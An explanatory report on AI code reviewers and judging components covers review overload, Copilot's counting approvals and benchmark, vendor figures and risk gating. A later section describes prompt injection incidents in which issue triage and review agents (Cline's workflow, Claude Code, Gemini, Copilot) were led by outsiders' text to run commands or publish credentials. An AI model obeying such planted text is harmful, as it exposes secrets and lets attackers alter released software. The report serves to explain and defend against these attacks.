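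But their existing checks were often informal. Some teams had no common guidelines for decomposition and relied on finding gaps in meetings with the team that received the requirements. One engineer expected to discover a problem when testing the function. If a model were added to such a process, the required "human review" could therefore be little more than a conversation between colleagues.

Hoàng and Rååd built a tool in which engineers approve the retrieved standards, past examples and system information before a model writes the new requirements. They can remove irrelevant material early, but they also have more to check, and working out whether an old example applied could offset some of the effort saved.

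*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Many used language models to write reports, but thought it much less feasible to use them for analysing incidents. As they delegated more decisions to the models, their main worry shifted from false alarms to missed attacks. The Volvo Penta interviewees likewise named a missed requirement as the most serious risk. Competitive pressure still made many of the security staff keen to adopt the models, and they rarely had the safeguards they recommended.

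What people say in interviews may differ from what they do at work. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed developers about security and watched them write code with AI. None of the developers in the coding sessions included security requirements in their first prompts, even those who had just described the relevant weaknesses. The paper suggests that developers now think about security mainly when they review code, which makes thorough review more important.

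### More changes than people can read

Thorough review is harder when models produce more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

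The company eventually reached its target, and by the end about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

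People commented on more pull requests than before, although the percentage they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests the company once had, it later had about 310. The number with human comments rose from 39 to roughly 65, but the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

The study found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-authored changes. This is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The shift may be smaller elsewhere, because this company bought AI tools without usage limits and encouraged their use.

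Results from open-source projects are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in repositories for AI research and development, another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it.

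Heavy workloads also make automation bias more likely. According to research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip independent checks more often when under mental strain. An overloaded engineer who sees that a model has found no problems may approve the change without reading it. In that case the model's verdict determines whether the change is approved, even though it is officially only advisory.

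### Making human review effective

Reviewers first need enough time. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. The company's figures support such planning, but none of the experiments described here tested how the time available affects the number of wrong verdicts people catch. More time may not be enough on its own. In the student experiment, those who took longer did worse, probably because less skilled or less motivated students were also slower.

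Showing the evidence beside the verdict should also help. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments, outside software review, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the model's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone, but increased it in some other cases. A rejection of the alarm design meets that condition better than an acceptance does. For an accepted design, the component could at least quote the polling interval, the two-miss rule and the time limit, with a page reference for each. Researchers have yet to show that this layout helps engineers catch wrong verdicts.

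Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the model's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, experiments on other kinds of decision have shown that this reduces over-reliance. Tufano and colleagues recommend it for their field, and Broccia and colleagues for theirs, but neither group tested it. Working this way loses most of the hoped-for time savings, because the person does a full review first.

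GitHub recommends the reverse order, according to *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. In a guide, GitHub advises teams to run its AI reviewer first and have the code's author deal with the obvious problems before a person reviews the change and makes the final decision. This saves reviewers from commenting on style and missing error handling, but the AI review may steer their attention if they can see it.

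A team could combine the two by showing the model's comments to the author first, and to the reviewer only after she has recorded her own. Meta tested something similar in late 2024 with code patches that a model wrote in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers saw the patches, because the reviewers felt responsible for checking them. When Meta showed the patches to authors and collapsed them for reviewers, the delay disappeared. The experiment measured time, so we don't know whether the reviewers also found more faults.

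Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to reject a change that the model has approved. This is mostly a recommendation, as none of the experiments here compared reviewers with and without that authority. But the data-labelling experiment suggests that formal authority is not enough, because people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took more effort. If approving the alarm design takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a meeting, a busy engineer has a reason to accept the verdict even when she doubts it.

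## Records from deployed systems: review, alert triage and release decisions

In an experiment, researchers know which programs are faulty because they planted the faults or collected labels. A company that uses a judging component on real work can record millions of verdicts, but it doesn't know which were right. It has to estimate success from what it can observe, such as whether a developer changed the line the component criticised. Most published figures also come from companies that sell the component or depend on it.

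GitHub's Copilot code review had handled more than 60 million reviews by May 2026, according to @IT. Models also write much of the code it reviews. According to GitHub's annual report, cited in Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

### When Copilot's approval counts

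Copilot at first only commented on pull requests and left the decision to people. Since 1 September 2026, each of its reviews has also included an approval assessment of whether the change is ready. The assessment alone does not affect merging, but according to GitHub, administrators can now let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires.

This setting is off by default and still in public preview. A company can forbid such approvals everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations and repositories. A repository's administrators can also limit them to certain file paths. If someone adds a commit after Copilot approves a change, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

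Limiting Copilot's approvals to certain file paths helps only if changes to those files are low-risk. Suppose the corrected alarm polls every 0.9 seconds and reads that interval from a configuration file. An administrator who considers configuration harmless might let Copilot approve changes there, and a one-line edit from 0.9 to 1.5 would bring back the original fault.

GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a changelog entry from 17 November, introduces an "Adaptive" setting, with which Copilot judges each change's complexity and risk and then picks one of three levels of review: Lite, Balanced or Max. GitHub says that a documentation update may need only Lite, while a change to login code benefits from Max. The risk of the edit to the polling interval would be hard to judge because the edit is tiny but dangerous. If Copilot mistook it for a routine change, it would get only a Lite review.

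GitHub also planned to move teams that had chosen no level from Lite to Balanced on 28 September, according to *GitHub Copilot*, an article in the German digital-magazin. The new default is more thorough, but any error rates these teams had measured under Lite would no longer apply.

On GitLab, by contrast, a team may let the platform's reviewer, Duo, approve a change, but the approval never counts towards the required number. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) describes another GitHub feature, Agent Merge, which repairs failing checks, responds to reviewers' comments and, if the developer allows it, merges the change once it meets the repository's conditions. A team that turned on both GitHub features could merge code that no person had read, unless its other rules required a human reviewer.

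### GitHub's benchmark

Before GitHub changes its reviewer, it tests the new version on ReviewBench, a public benchmark that Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) introduced in October. The benchmark contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. Very small changes make up a smaller share of these than of pull requests on GitHub as a whole, because review matters most for substantial changes.

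Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* reports that GitHub made the reference labels by gathering possible issues from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. GitHub then merged duplicates and assessed the remaining issues against a common set of criteria to produce a list of known issues for each pull request.

ReviewBench scores a reviewer in two ways. The "grounded" figures compare its comments with the list, so a comment about a real issue that GitHub missed counts as wrong. The "augmented" figures correct for this by using an AI judge to check whether each extra comment is valid. GitHub uses grounded recall, the share of listed issues that a reviewer finds, as its main measure for comparing systems.

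That measure favours a reviewer whose underlying model contributed to the list. Suppose one model supplied 40 of 100 listed issues. If a reviewer based on that model finds 80% of those 40 but only 50% of the other 60, its recall is 62%. GitHub's assessment step can remove invalid issues, but it cannot add issues that no source noticed. Users can inspect the test data, and where they can trace issues to their sources, they should recalculate recall without those supplied by Copilot or a related model.

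The public ranking may also overstate the quality of systems that enter repeatedly. After a system's first entry, ReviewBench publishes a new score only if it beats the old one. A team that resubmitted the same reviewer several times could therefore rise in the ranking by luck. Each submission runs three times on the full set, which reduces this effect.

### Several reviewers, one review

GitHub used to have one model run review each change. It now gives the same change to several reviewers and combines their comments. 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, a Korean news report, sets out the reasoning. If one reviewer has probability p of noticing a certain bug, the chance that at least one of n independent reviewers notices it is

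1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of catching a bug, at least one of two reviewers catches it 84% of the time, and at least one of three catches it 94% of the time. The gains shrink after about the third run of the same model, because each model misses some bugs on nearly every run. GitHub therefore combines models from different companies.

On ReviewBench, with a budget of $3 per review, the best set-up using one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and the best mixture of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%. According to 송, GitHub notes that the best mixture can never do worse, because its options include using only one model. Some of the 4.9-point gain may be luck, because GitHub chose the best result from a larger set of options on the same 219 pull requests. A fresh set might show a smaller difference.

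More reviewers also raise more false alarms, and GitHub has two ways to remove them. The cheaper one is voting, in which software groups the comments that describe the same issue and publishes only those that enough reviewers raised. In the more expensive one, another model, which can open files outside the proposed change, checks each comment, resolves disagreements and writes the final review.

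송 retells GitHub's example of a change to a program that stores product data. All three reviewers noticed that the code gave a time limit in seconds where the program expected milliseconds. Two noticed that old product names would remain in storage. One wrongly warned that the program would crash if a product was missing, when another file already handled that case.

| Votes needed | Comments published | Precision | Recall |
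|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two real bugs, one false alarm | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | two real bugs | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | one real bug | 100% | 50% |

Two votes would be best here, but the best number varies from change to change. The checking model could reach the same result by opening the other file and reading how the program handles missing products.

Voting creates a more serious problem for safety because it can discard bugs that few reviewers notice. With four reviewers and a requirement of two votes, a bug that each reviewer notices 60% of the time appears in the final review 82% of the time. But a bug that each notices only 20% of the time appears 18% of the time, slightly less often than with a single reviewer, even though at least one of the four would notice it 59% of the time. The fault in the alarm design could easily be a bug of this kind, since a reviewer has to connect a polling interval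 in one file with a two-miss rule in another. Teams that use voting on dangerous products should at least keep the discarded comments where an engineer can read them.

### What GitHub measured in use

GitHub tested the three levels on real pull requests, and Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports the results. The Lite and Balanced experiments covered 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside the company. GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and its owner, Microsoft.

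| Level | Reviewers | How Copilot combines them | Issues caught (estimate) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | A further model checks | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, from three models | A further model checks | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

At the Balanced level, 75% of comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three levels. Lite and Balanced each left just over one comment per review, so Balanced produces about one wrong comment for every four changes reviewed. That is few enough for developers to keep reading the comments, and a much lighter burden than in the earlier example, where 17 of 20 rejections were wrong.

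Even Max missed about a third of the issues by GitHub's own estimate. Its lead over Balanced is uncertain because Max reviewed different changes, written by developers at two companies. The figures are about Copilot's comments and don't give the share of its approvals that went to defective changes, which an administrator needs to know before letting those approvals count. If each faulty change had one issue and Copilot approved whenever it found nothing, the Balanced level's false acceptance rate would be about 39%. Real changes often have several issues of different severity, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

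It is also unclear how much the reviewers in the Balanced level differ. 송 reports that all three use GPT-6.1 Sol and that GPT-6 Astra combines their comments. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a changelog entry from 6 November, describes "three reviewer models" and another that combines their findings. Three runs of one model would share its blind spots, so GitHub's own argument for mixing models would apply only to the model that does the checking.

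GitHub's earlier figures used looser measures of success. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that GitHub tracks developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether they resolve an issue before merging. A new design that let the reviewer explore the repository raised positive feedback by 8.1%. A stronger reasoning model raised it by another 6% but made reviews 16% slower. Copilot commented in 71% of reviews, with an average of 5.1 comments per review, and found nothing to report in the other 29%.

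GitHub presents the silent reviews as a benefit because they spare developers from noise, and many of these changes may well have been sound. But developers can only give a thumbs-down to a comment, so their feedback can't be used to tell how many silent reviews missed a bug.

### Code review at other companies

Anthropic has gone further in letting models decide which of its code changes need a human reviewer. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* summarises the company's October 2026 account of how its Claude Code team works. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Several agents look for bugs in each change, and others vote on the findings. Any comment that remains blocks the merge until someone fixes the code or gives a reason for closing the comment.

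A classifier then assigns each change a risk level. High-risk changes need approval from two people and medium-risk changes from one. Low-risk changes, such as documentation or internal features, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. A second classifier can still send a change to a person when the first would not.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted, or undid, fell by over 40%. Anthropic measured this itself and sells a public version of the reviewer. The result is encouraging, but the number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. The team can also disable a faulty feature with a switch, without reverting its code, so some failures would not appear in the figure.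 It also changed many other parts of its process at the same time, including tests and staged releases, so the reviewer may not account for all of the improvement.

Google's peer-reviewed paper *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, which checks changes in C++, Java, Python and Go against the company's written coding practices. Google rolled it out to tens of thousands of developers and reports a positive effect on their work. This result doesn't show that the model could find an unknown bug, because here both the model and the developer had a written practice to compare the code with.

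ByteDance's *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes a code review tool in which one model looks for violations of a list of review rules and a second filters its comments. The precision of the comments was 75%, but developers later changed only 26.7% of the code that the tool had flagged in Go, the company's main language. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor or the deadline is close. A vendor could therefore report either figure for the same tool, and a buyer can't usefully compare one company's precision with another's rate of changed code.

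In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), Cihan, Haratian and colleagues studied a company where about 238 people had access to an AI reviewer. They focused on three projects with 4,335 pull requests, 1,568 of which the tool reviewed. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. Most survey respondents reported a minor improvement in code quality, but some complained of faulty reviews and unnecessary corrections. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though the trend differed between projects. The increase is consistent with the experiments on professional reviewers, in which being given a review saved them no time.

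### Sorting static-analysis warnings

A static analyser often cannot determine which paths through the code can occur, so many of its warnings are false. For instance, it may warn that a function could divide by zero even though every caller has already checked that the divisor is positive.

To sort these warnings, software collects the code around each reported line, along with any related functions, and asks a language model whether the fault can really happen. The model has to find the callers' check or establish that it is missing. In this task, false acceptance means dismissing a warning about a real defect, which is particularly unfortunate because another tool had already found it.

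*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested this method on 433 warnings from advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent, of which 328 were false alarms and 105 pointed to real defects. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check a warning by hand. The best methods combined a language model with conventional analysis. They removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and cost 0.1 to 12 cents per warning. At 15 minutes each, checking all 328 false alarms by hand would take 82 hours, so removing 94% of them would save about 77 hours.

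The paper reports high recall for these methods, but for each percentage point of recall lost, the model would hide about one of the 105 defects that the company's analyser would have reported.

*Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) used a language model to help determine whether the conditions along a path through a program could all be true together. The method removed 72% to 96% of false alarms but also dismissed three of 45 real bugs, a false acceptance rate of nearly 7%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how developers treat the unfiltered warnings. If they ignore the analyser because most of its warnings are false, the filter could lead them to fix more bugs. If they work through every warning, the filter hides three bugs that they would have fixed.

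Checking candidates by hand takes a lot of time even when nearly a third of them are real. Help Net Security's report on Copilot's reviewers mentions a study by the security company Forescout, in which researchers tested and reviewed 312 possible vulnerabilities in networking software and confirmed 99. According to the report, the automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation took about 80 more, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate.

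A team can save some of this effort without hiding any warnings. GitLab Duo, for example, flags security scan warnings that are probably false. GitLab gives no error rates for this feature, but an engineer can still read the flagged warnings. She can start with the unflagged ones and look at the rest when she has time. She saves no effort if she reads them all, and if she never reads the flagged ones, they are in effect hidden.

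### Holding back risky changes

Meta's *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes models that score each code change, before release, for its risk of causing an incident. Meta's researchers trained the models on past changes, some of which had led to severe faults affecting users. The company can then hold back changes whose scores exceed a limit. It uses a lenient limit in ordinary weeks and stricter ones at weekends or when a failure would do more damage.

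A team that held back 10% of changes at random would stop about 10% of the incidents, so a useful model has to do much better than that. Meta compared language models trained on its own code with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that combines a few measured features of a change into a probability. The last column is calculated from the ratios Meta published.

| Share of changes held back | Incidents stopped by random choice | Logistic regression | Best language models |
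|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The language models helped most when Meta could hold back only a few changes, and they improved little on the simpler method when it held back half. A smaller language model, StarBERT, did worse than logistic regression at all three limits.

Even the best result leaves a difficult trade-off between preventing incidents and delaying harmless changes. If 20 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, holding back the 1,000 rated riskiest stops about eight incidents, lets the other 12 through and delays about 992 harmless changes. Holding back half stops about 18 incidents but delays nearly 5,000 harmless changes. This would be a poor gate for a patient monitor, but it can be worthwhile for a website, where a delay may last only a day and people can review the held changes before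 releasing them.

Meta also uses the scores to relax code freezes, which companies often impose before a major event so that no change can cause trouble. *Diff Risk Score* (2025) reports that Meta let low-risk changes through during a freeze in 2024, and that more than 10,000 went ahead with little effect on its services. A missed risk matters more here because the change would otherwise have waited.

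Using a risk model also degrades the data needed to test it. When Meta holds back a change and its author fixes it, nobody learns whether the original would have caused an incident. The next model then trains on a history that lacks many of the most informative failures. To learn whether flagged changes would cause incidents, a company could release a few of them at random, but only where an incident would do little harm and be easy to undo.

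### What usage data leave out

A company can't calculate what share of bugs its reviewer catches without knowing how many bugs there were. Help Net Security reports that GitHub estimates this from how much additional human review its changes need. Suppose a set of changes contains ten bugs, Copilot finds six, and people find another two. Copilot's estimated catch rate is then six of eight, or 75%, because nobody knows about the remaining two bugs. If people are busier and find only one, the estimate rises to six of seven, or 86%, even though Copilot found the same six bugs.

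At the company studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues, the share of pull requests with a human comment fell by nearly half as the number of changes grew. A record based on human comments would make the AI reviewer look better during such a period. Missed defects may come to light later, when a product fails, but the company must then trace each failure back to a change and its review.

Developers' responses to a review comment are an imperfect test of whether it was right, because they may change working code when agreeing is quicker than arguing. GitHub now collects better information, according to its changelog entry *Copilot code review* (27 August 2026). A developer who closes a comment can mark it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". The last two labels distinguish correct but unimportant comments from mistaken ones, but "Addressed" still covers both repaired bugs and needless edits.

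Coding agents weaken the measure further. GitLab suggests telling an agent to read Duo's comments and address those it judges convincing, and Agent Merge can respond to reviewers' feedback by itself. When one model changes code in response to another model's comment, the change shows only that the two agree. Also, at Anthropic a comment blocks the merge until someone deals with it, so developers would act on most comments even if many were wrong.

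Human approval is not a perfect standard either. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four experienced maintainers of open-source projects judged 296 AI-written code changes, along with human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so some disagreement between Copilot and a developer is to be expected even when neither has made a clear mistake.

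GitHub often uses a model to do the scoring as well. In a live test of Lite, it compared the new group of reviewers with the single reviewer it had used before. The share of comments that an AI model judged to have prompted a code change rose by 8%, recall rose by 13.6%, and the cost per review fell by 8%. The increases are relative, so a rise of 13.6% could mean going from 50% to about 57%. A scoring model that makes the same errors on both systems can still compare them fairly, provided it doesn't favour the style of one of them. Its scores are much weaker evidence of how many comments were right.

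A company could learn more by randomly selecting changes that the automated reviewer passed without comment and having engineers review them fully without knowing its verdict. The 29% of GitHub's reviews that produced no comments would be a good place to start. The engineers would miss some bugs too, but the company would at least have a count of errors that ordinary usage data don't record.

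## Incident reports: hostile text and models with too much access

Most developers who submit code to an automated reviewer want it to find their mistakes. But a judging component may receive text from someone who wants a wrong verdict or wants to use its access to the project's systems. Much of what it reads comes from the people with the most to gain from misleading it. For example, a supplier writes the design document that a customer checks, and any user can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public GitHub repository or propose a change and describe it.

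Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction, although its operator never gave that instruction. A conventional checker's rules are in its program and the artefact it checks is in a separate file, so the artefact normally can't change the rules. A language model receives the team's criteria and the supplier's document as one sequence of text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish the material to assess from the instructions to follow. CyberScoop quotes a researcher at the security company Aikido who attributes this weakness to the core architecture of most AI models.

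Even changes of wording that aren't meant to influence a verdict can shift it, and an attacker can choose wording for its effect and keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An error rate measured on artefacts that weren't written to deceive is therefore a poor predictor of how well a component will resist an attacker.

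Many pipelines now contain such components. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,265 workflows that run a coding agent on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. The researchers inferred that 38% review changes and 34% triage issues (sort them and decide how to handle each one). Only about 6% write code to carry out a request.

### Real attacks

Cline is a coding agent that developers install on their own computers. On 21 December 2025, the company behind it added a workflow in which Claude triaged incoming issues. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account of what followed, any GitHub user could start this workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine running the workflow while it analysed the issue.

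The workflow could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code. However, it shared a cache (files that jobs reuse to save time) with the nightly release workflow, which had the credentials for publishing Cline. Anyone who took control of the triage step could reach those credentials through the cache.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. The company did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, so the exposed token still worked. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which remained available for about eight hours.

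The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that Cline's users had not asked for. Rizwan reports that the company found no malicious code, no access to user data and no other unauthorised release. Khan, in *Clinejection*, points out that the credentials at risk also covered Cline's code editor extension, so an attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers.

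Claude's ability to run commands mattered far more than its verdicts on the issues, since a maintainer could have moved a wrongly sorted issue in seconds. Rizwan calls this setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The company has abandoned AI triage and says that any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands. Its publishing workflows no longer use the cache or a permanent npm token, and staff now test that old credentials have stopped working.

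Microsoft (2026) has also seen real injection attempts in public repositories that use AI tools from several vendors. In one case, a stranger's feature request led a bot to add malicious code to a documentation page and propose the change. If a maintainer or an automated rule had merged it, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice. The bot could edit files and open pull requests as well as judge, which left the merge decision as the remaining safeguard.

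### Demonstrations by researchers

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that outsiders could extract credentials from three AI tools on GitHub Actions (Techzine, *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*). Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security flaws, had access to an Anthropic key and a GitHub token. In the demonstration, it published both in a comment on the change. Google's Gemini tool published its own key while handling an issue. GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code to resolve issues, exposed four credentials despite three layers of protection.

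Anthropic rated the flaw in its reviewer as critical and changed the documentation. According to ThreatCluster, the documentation now describes the tool as "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and suitable only for trusted pull requests. It also recommends a setting that prevents workflows from running on outsiders' changes until a maintainer has reviewed them. This is sound advice, but limiting the tool to trusted pull requests defeats much of its purpose, since strangers' changes most need a security review. GitHub at first called the Copilot finding a known architectural limitation. Its published plans include narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

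Microsoft found a related gap in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which teams use to review changes and triage issues. Anthropic had isolated the workflow's secrets from the tool that runs commands, but not from the tool that reads files. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers used this gap to obtain the Anthropic key. They reported it on 29 April, and Anthropic had blocked access to the sensitive files by 5 May.

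A third disclosure followed at the Black Hat security conference in August. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found flaws in how Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex handled public issues. In the Codex workflow, the model decided whether a new issue duplicated an old one, and an attacker could influence a second agent through the first. The attacks on Claude Code and Gemini CLI put credentials at risk, and the Claude Code attack could also have let an attacker change the repository.

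According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, the researchers demonstrated the flaws in the vendors' own repositories and warned that customers could inherit them through similar default settings. The vendors have issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. A product fix doesn't remove unnecessary permissions a team has granted in its own workflow.

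### Limiting what the component can do

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an AI workflow should never combine all three of these capabilities: reading untrusted text, having access to secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. A component that judges outsiders' work must read untrusted text, so it can have at most one of the other two.

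Telling the model to ignore instructions in the artefact is a weak defence. Microsoft suggests such a warning as an extra layer that blocks simple attempts. But Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that the same model interprets the warning and reads the hostile text.

**Read-only permissions** prevent the component from editing code or merging a change. GitHub recommends them as the default in the guide that @IT reports on. Yet Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 19% of workflows triggered by issues or comments explicitly declare what their access token may do. The rest rely on defaults, which may not be strict. Read-only access still exposes everything the component can read, such as private code. A permission list can also omit an important connection, as happened with Cline's cache.

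**Keeping secrets out of the judging step** leaves an attacker no credentials to steal except the model's API key, which both Guan and Microsoft's researchers obtained. A team can keep this key in a separate program that calls the model, outside the environment where the model's tools run. Microsoft also recommends using a separate key for each workflow and setting alerts for unusual use, which limit the damage from a theft. Even without a key, a component that reads an unreleased design and can send data over the internet could leak the design.

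The step that acts on the verdict can be separate from the model. The model is meant to reply "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no verdict" and do nothing else. An ordinary script checks that the reply is exactly one of these values, and only the script has permission to label an issue or let a change proceed. Without this check, hostile text can pass through the model's reply into a later command. Wang and colleagues found this route in 419 of the 496 workflows they judged exploitable.

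The explanation is harder to restrict because it has to be free text. If the script publishes it, confidential material may be exposed, and if a second model reads it, the attacker may influence that model too. Even the verdict is only partly protected, because an attacker who wants the 1.5-second alarm design to pass needs only the answer "compliant", which the script permits.

**Human approval for outside contributions** prevents strangers from starting the component on their own. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of workflows triggered by issues or comments restrict who can start them, but only 55% of the 327 workflows with a trigger that can expose secrets to changes from outside the project do so.

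Approval takes up some of the time the component was meant to save, and its value depends on how closely the maintainer looks. She needs to inspect the raw text, since the web page may not show everything the model receives. She may also let hostile text in without realising it, as happened in the Copilot demonstration when a user started the attack by assigning an outsider's issue to the agent. For a company that checks suppliers' designs, every document comes from outside, so careful approval would mean reading them all.

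These measures limit the damage from a successful injection, but they do not make the verdict correct. Hostile text can still make a component with no secrets, tools or internet connection accept the faulty alarm design, much as code comments swayed the judges tested by Moon and colleagues. If the component's approval counts towards merging, it can help put code into the product even when it is configured as "read-only". A team that uses such a gate still needs a check that the artefact's author cannot influence, such as the independent timing test.

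### How often attacks happen

Incident reports cannot show how often these failures occur. A demonstration proves that an attack can work on a particular version, and the Cline case proves that somebody misused an exposed credential. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many attacks were attempted and on how many components, and nobody has published either number.

The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest, but it counts exposed workflows instead of attacks. They used a program to trace outsiders' text through the configuration files of 13,392 workflows. In 881 of them, the text could reach a model's prompt or a later script, and 362 of these had an effective guard. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all workflows. In 307 of the 496, an attack could cause commands or other tools to run. Others had already publicly reported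 153 of the cases, but the flaws remained.

This percentage could overstate or understate the share of workflows at risk. The researchers did not attack the workflows, and some attacks might fail in practice because a necessary credential is missing or the repository has further protections. Their program also missed some exploitable cases. Because 79% of the exploitable workflows used the same general-purpose action for sending text to a model, the exploitable share may be quite different among dedicated code reviewers.

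Companies do not always publicise flaws either. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid for the April findings but published no security advisories, so people using older versions may not have known about the risk. The security vendor PointGuard AI reports that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of the August flaws when Novee disclosed them. This is mildly reassuring, but it only covers attacks that someone noticed and reported.

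An attack that changes only a judge's verdict is probably the hardest kind to notice, because a manipulated "compliant" in a log looks the same as a correct verdict or an ordinary error. An unauthorised release, by contrast, leaves a public package that a company can compare with its source code, as Cline did. The known cases mostly involve stolen credentials and unauthorised commands, but this may be because those are easier to detect, not because attackers haven't tried to change verdicts.

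## How much testing would justify trust

Removing a component's secrets and write access limits what an attacker can do through it, but doesn't show how far the team can rely on its ordinary verdicts. The team can find out by testing the component on the team's own artefacts, provided the team decides beforehand what result would be good enough.

### The decision and the cost of getting it wrong

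The team should first write down which decision the component makes, in which role, and which other checks remain. "Decide whether a polled alarm meets its time limit, as a filter, with engineers still running the timing test on every design" is specific enough to test. "Review designs" is too vague, because nobody could say which designs belong in the test or what counts as a correct verdict.

The consequences of the two errors then determine what error rates the team can tolerate. Suppose the filter saves an average of 15 minutes of review per design, 5% of designs are non-compliant, and each one that slips through causes 500 hours of later work. If the filter accepts a fraction f of the non-compliant designs, the expected later work per design is 0.05 × f × 500, or 25f hours. At f = 1% this is 15 minutes, which cancels the saving. This assumes that reviewers would have caught every non-compliant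 design. If they miss some too, the team should count only the additional misses.

The same reasoning can help a team choose between two prompts. The expected cost of errors per item is

π × a × A + (1 − π) × r × R

where π is the share of items that are non-compliant, a and r are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, and A and R are the costs of one error of each kind.

In Jin and Chen's tests on the MBPP programming tasks, GPT-4o had a false acceptance rate of 3.7% and a false rejection rate of 35.9% when it gave only a verdict. When it also had to explain the verdict, the rates were 0% and 74.1%. The table applies these figures to a project in which 5% of programs are non-compliant, and includes the option of accepting everything unchecked.

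| Option | Expected cost per program | Cheapest when a false acceptance costs |
|---|---|---|
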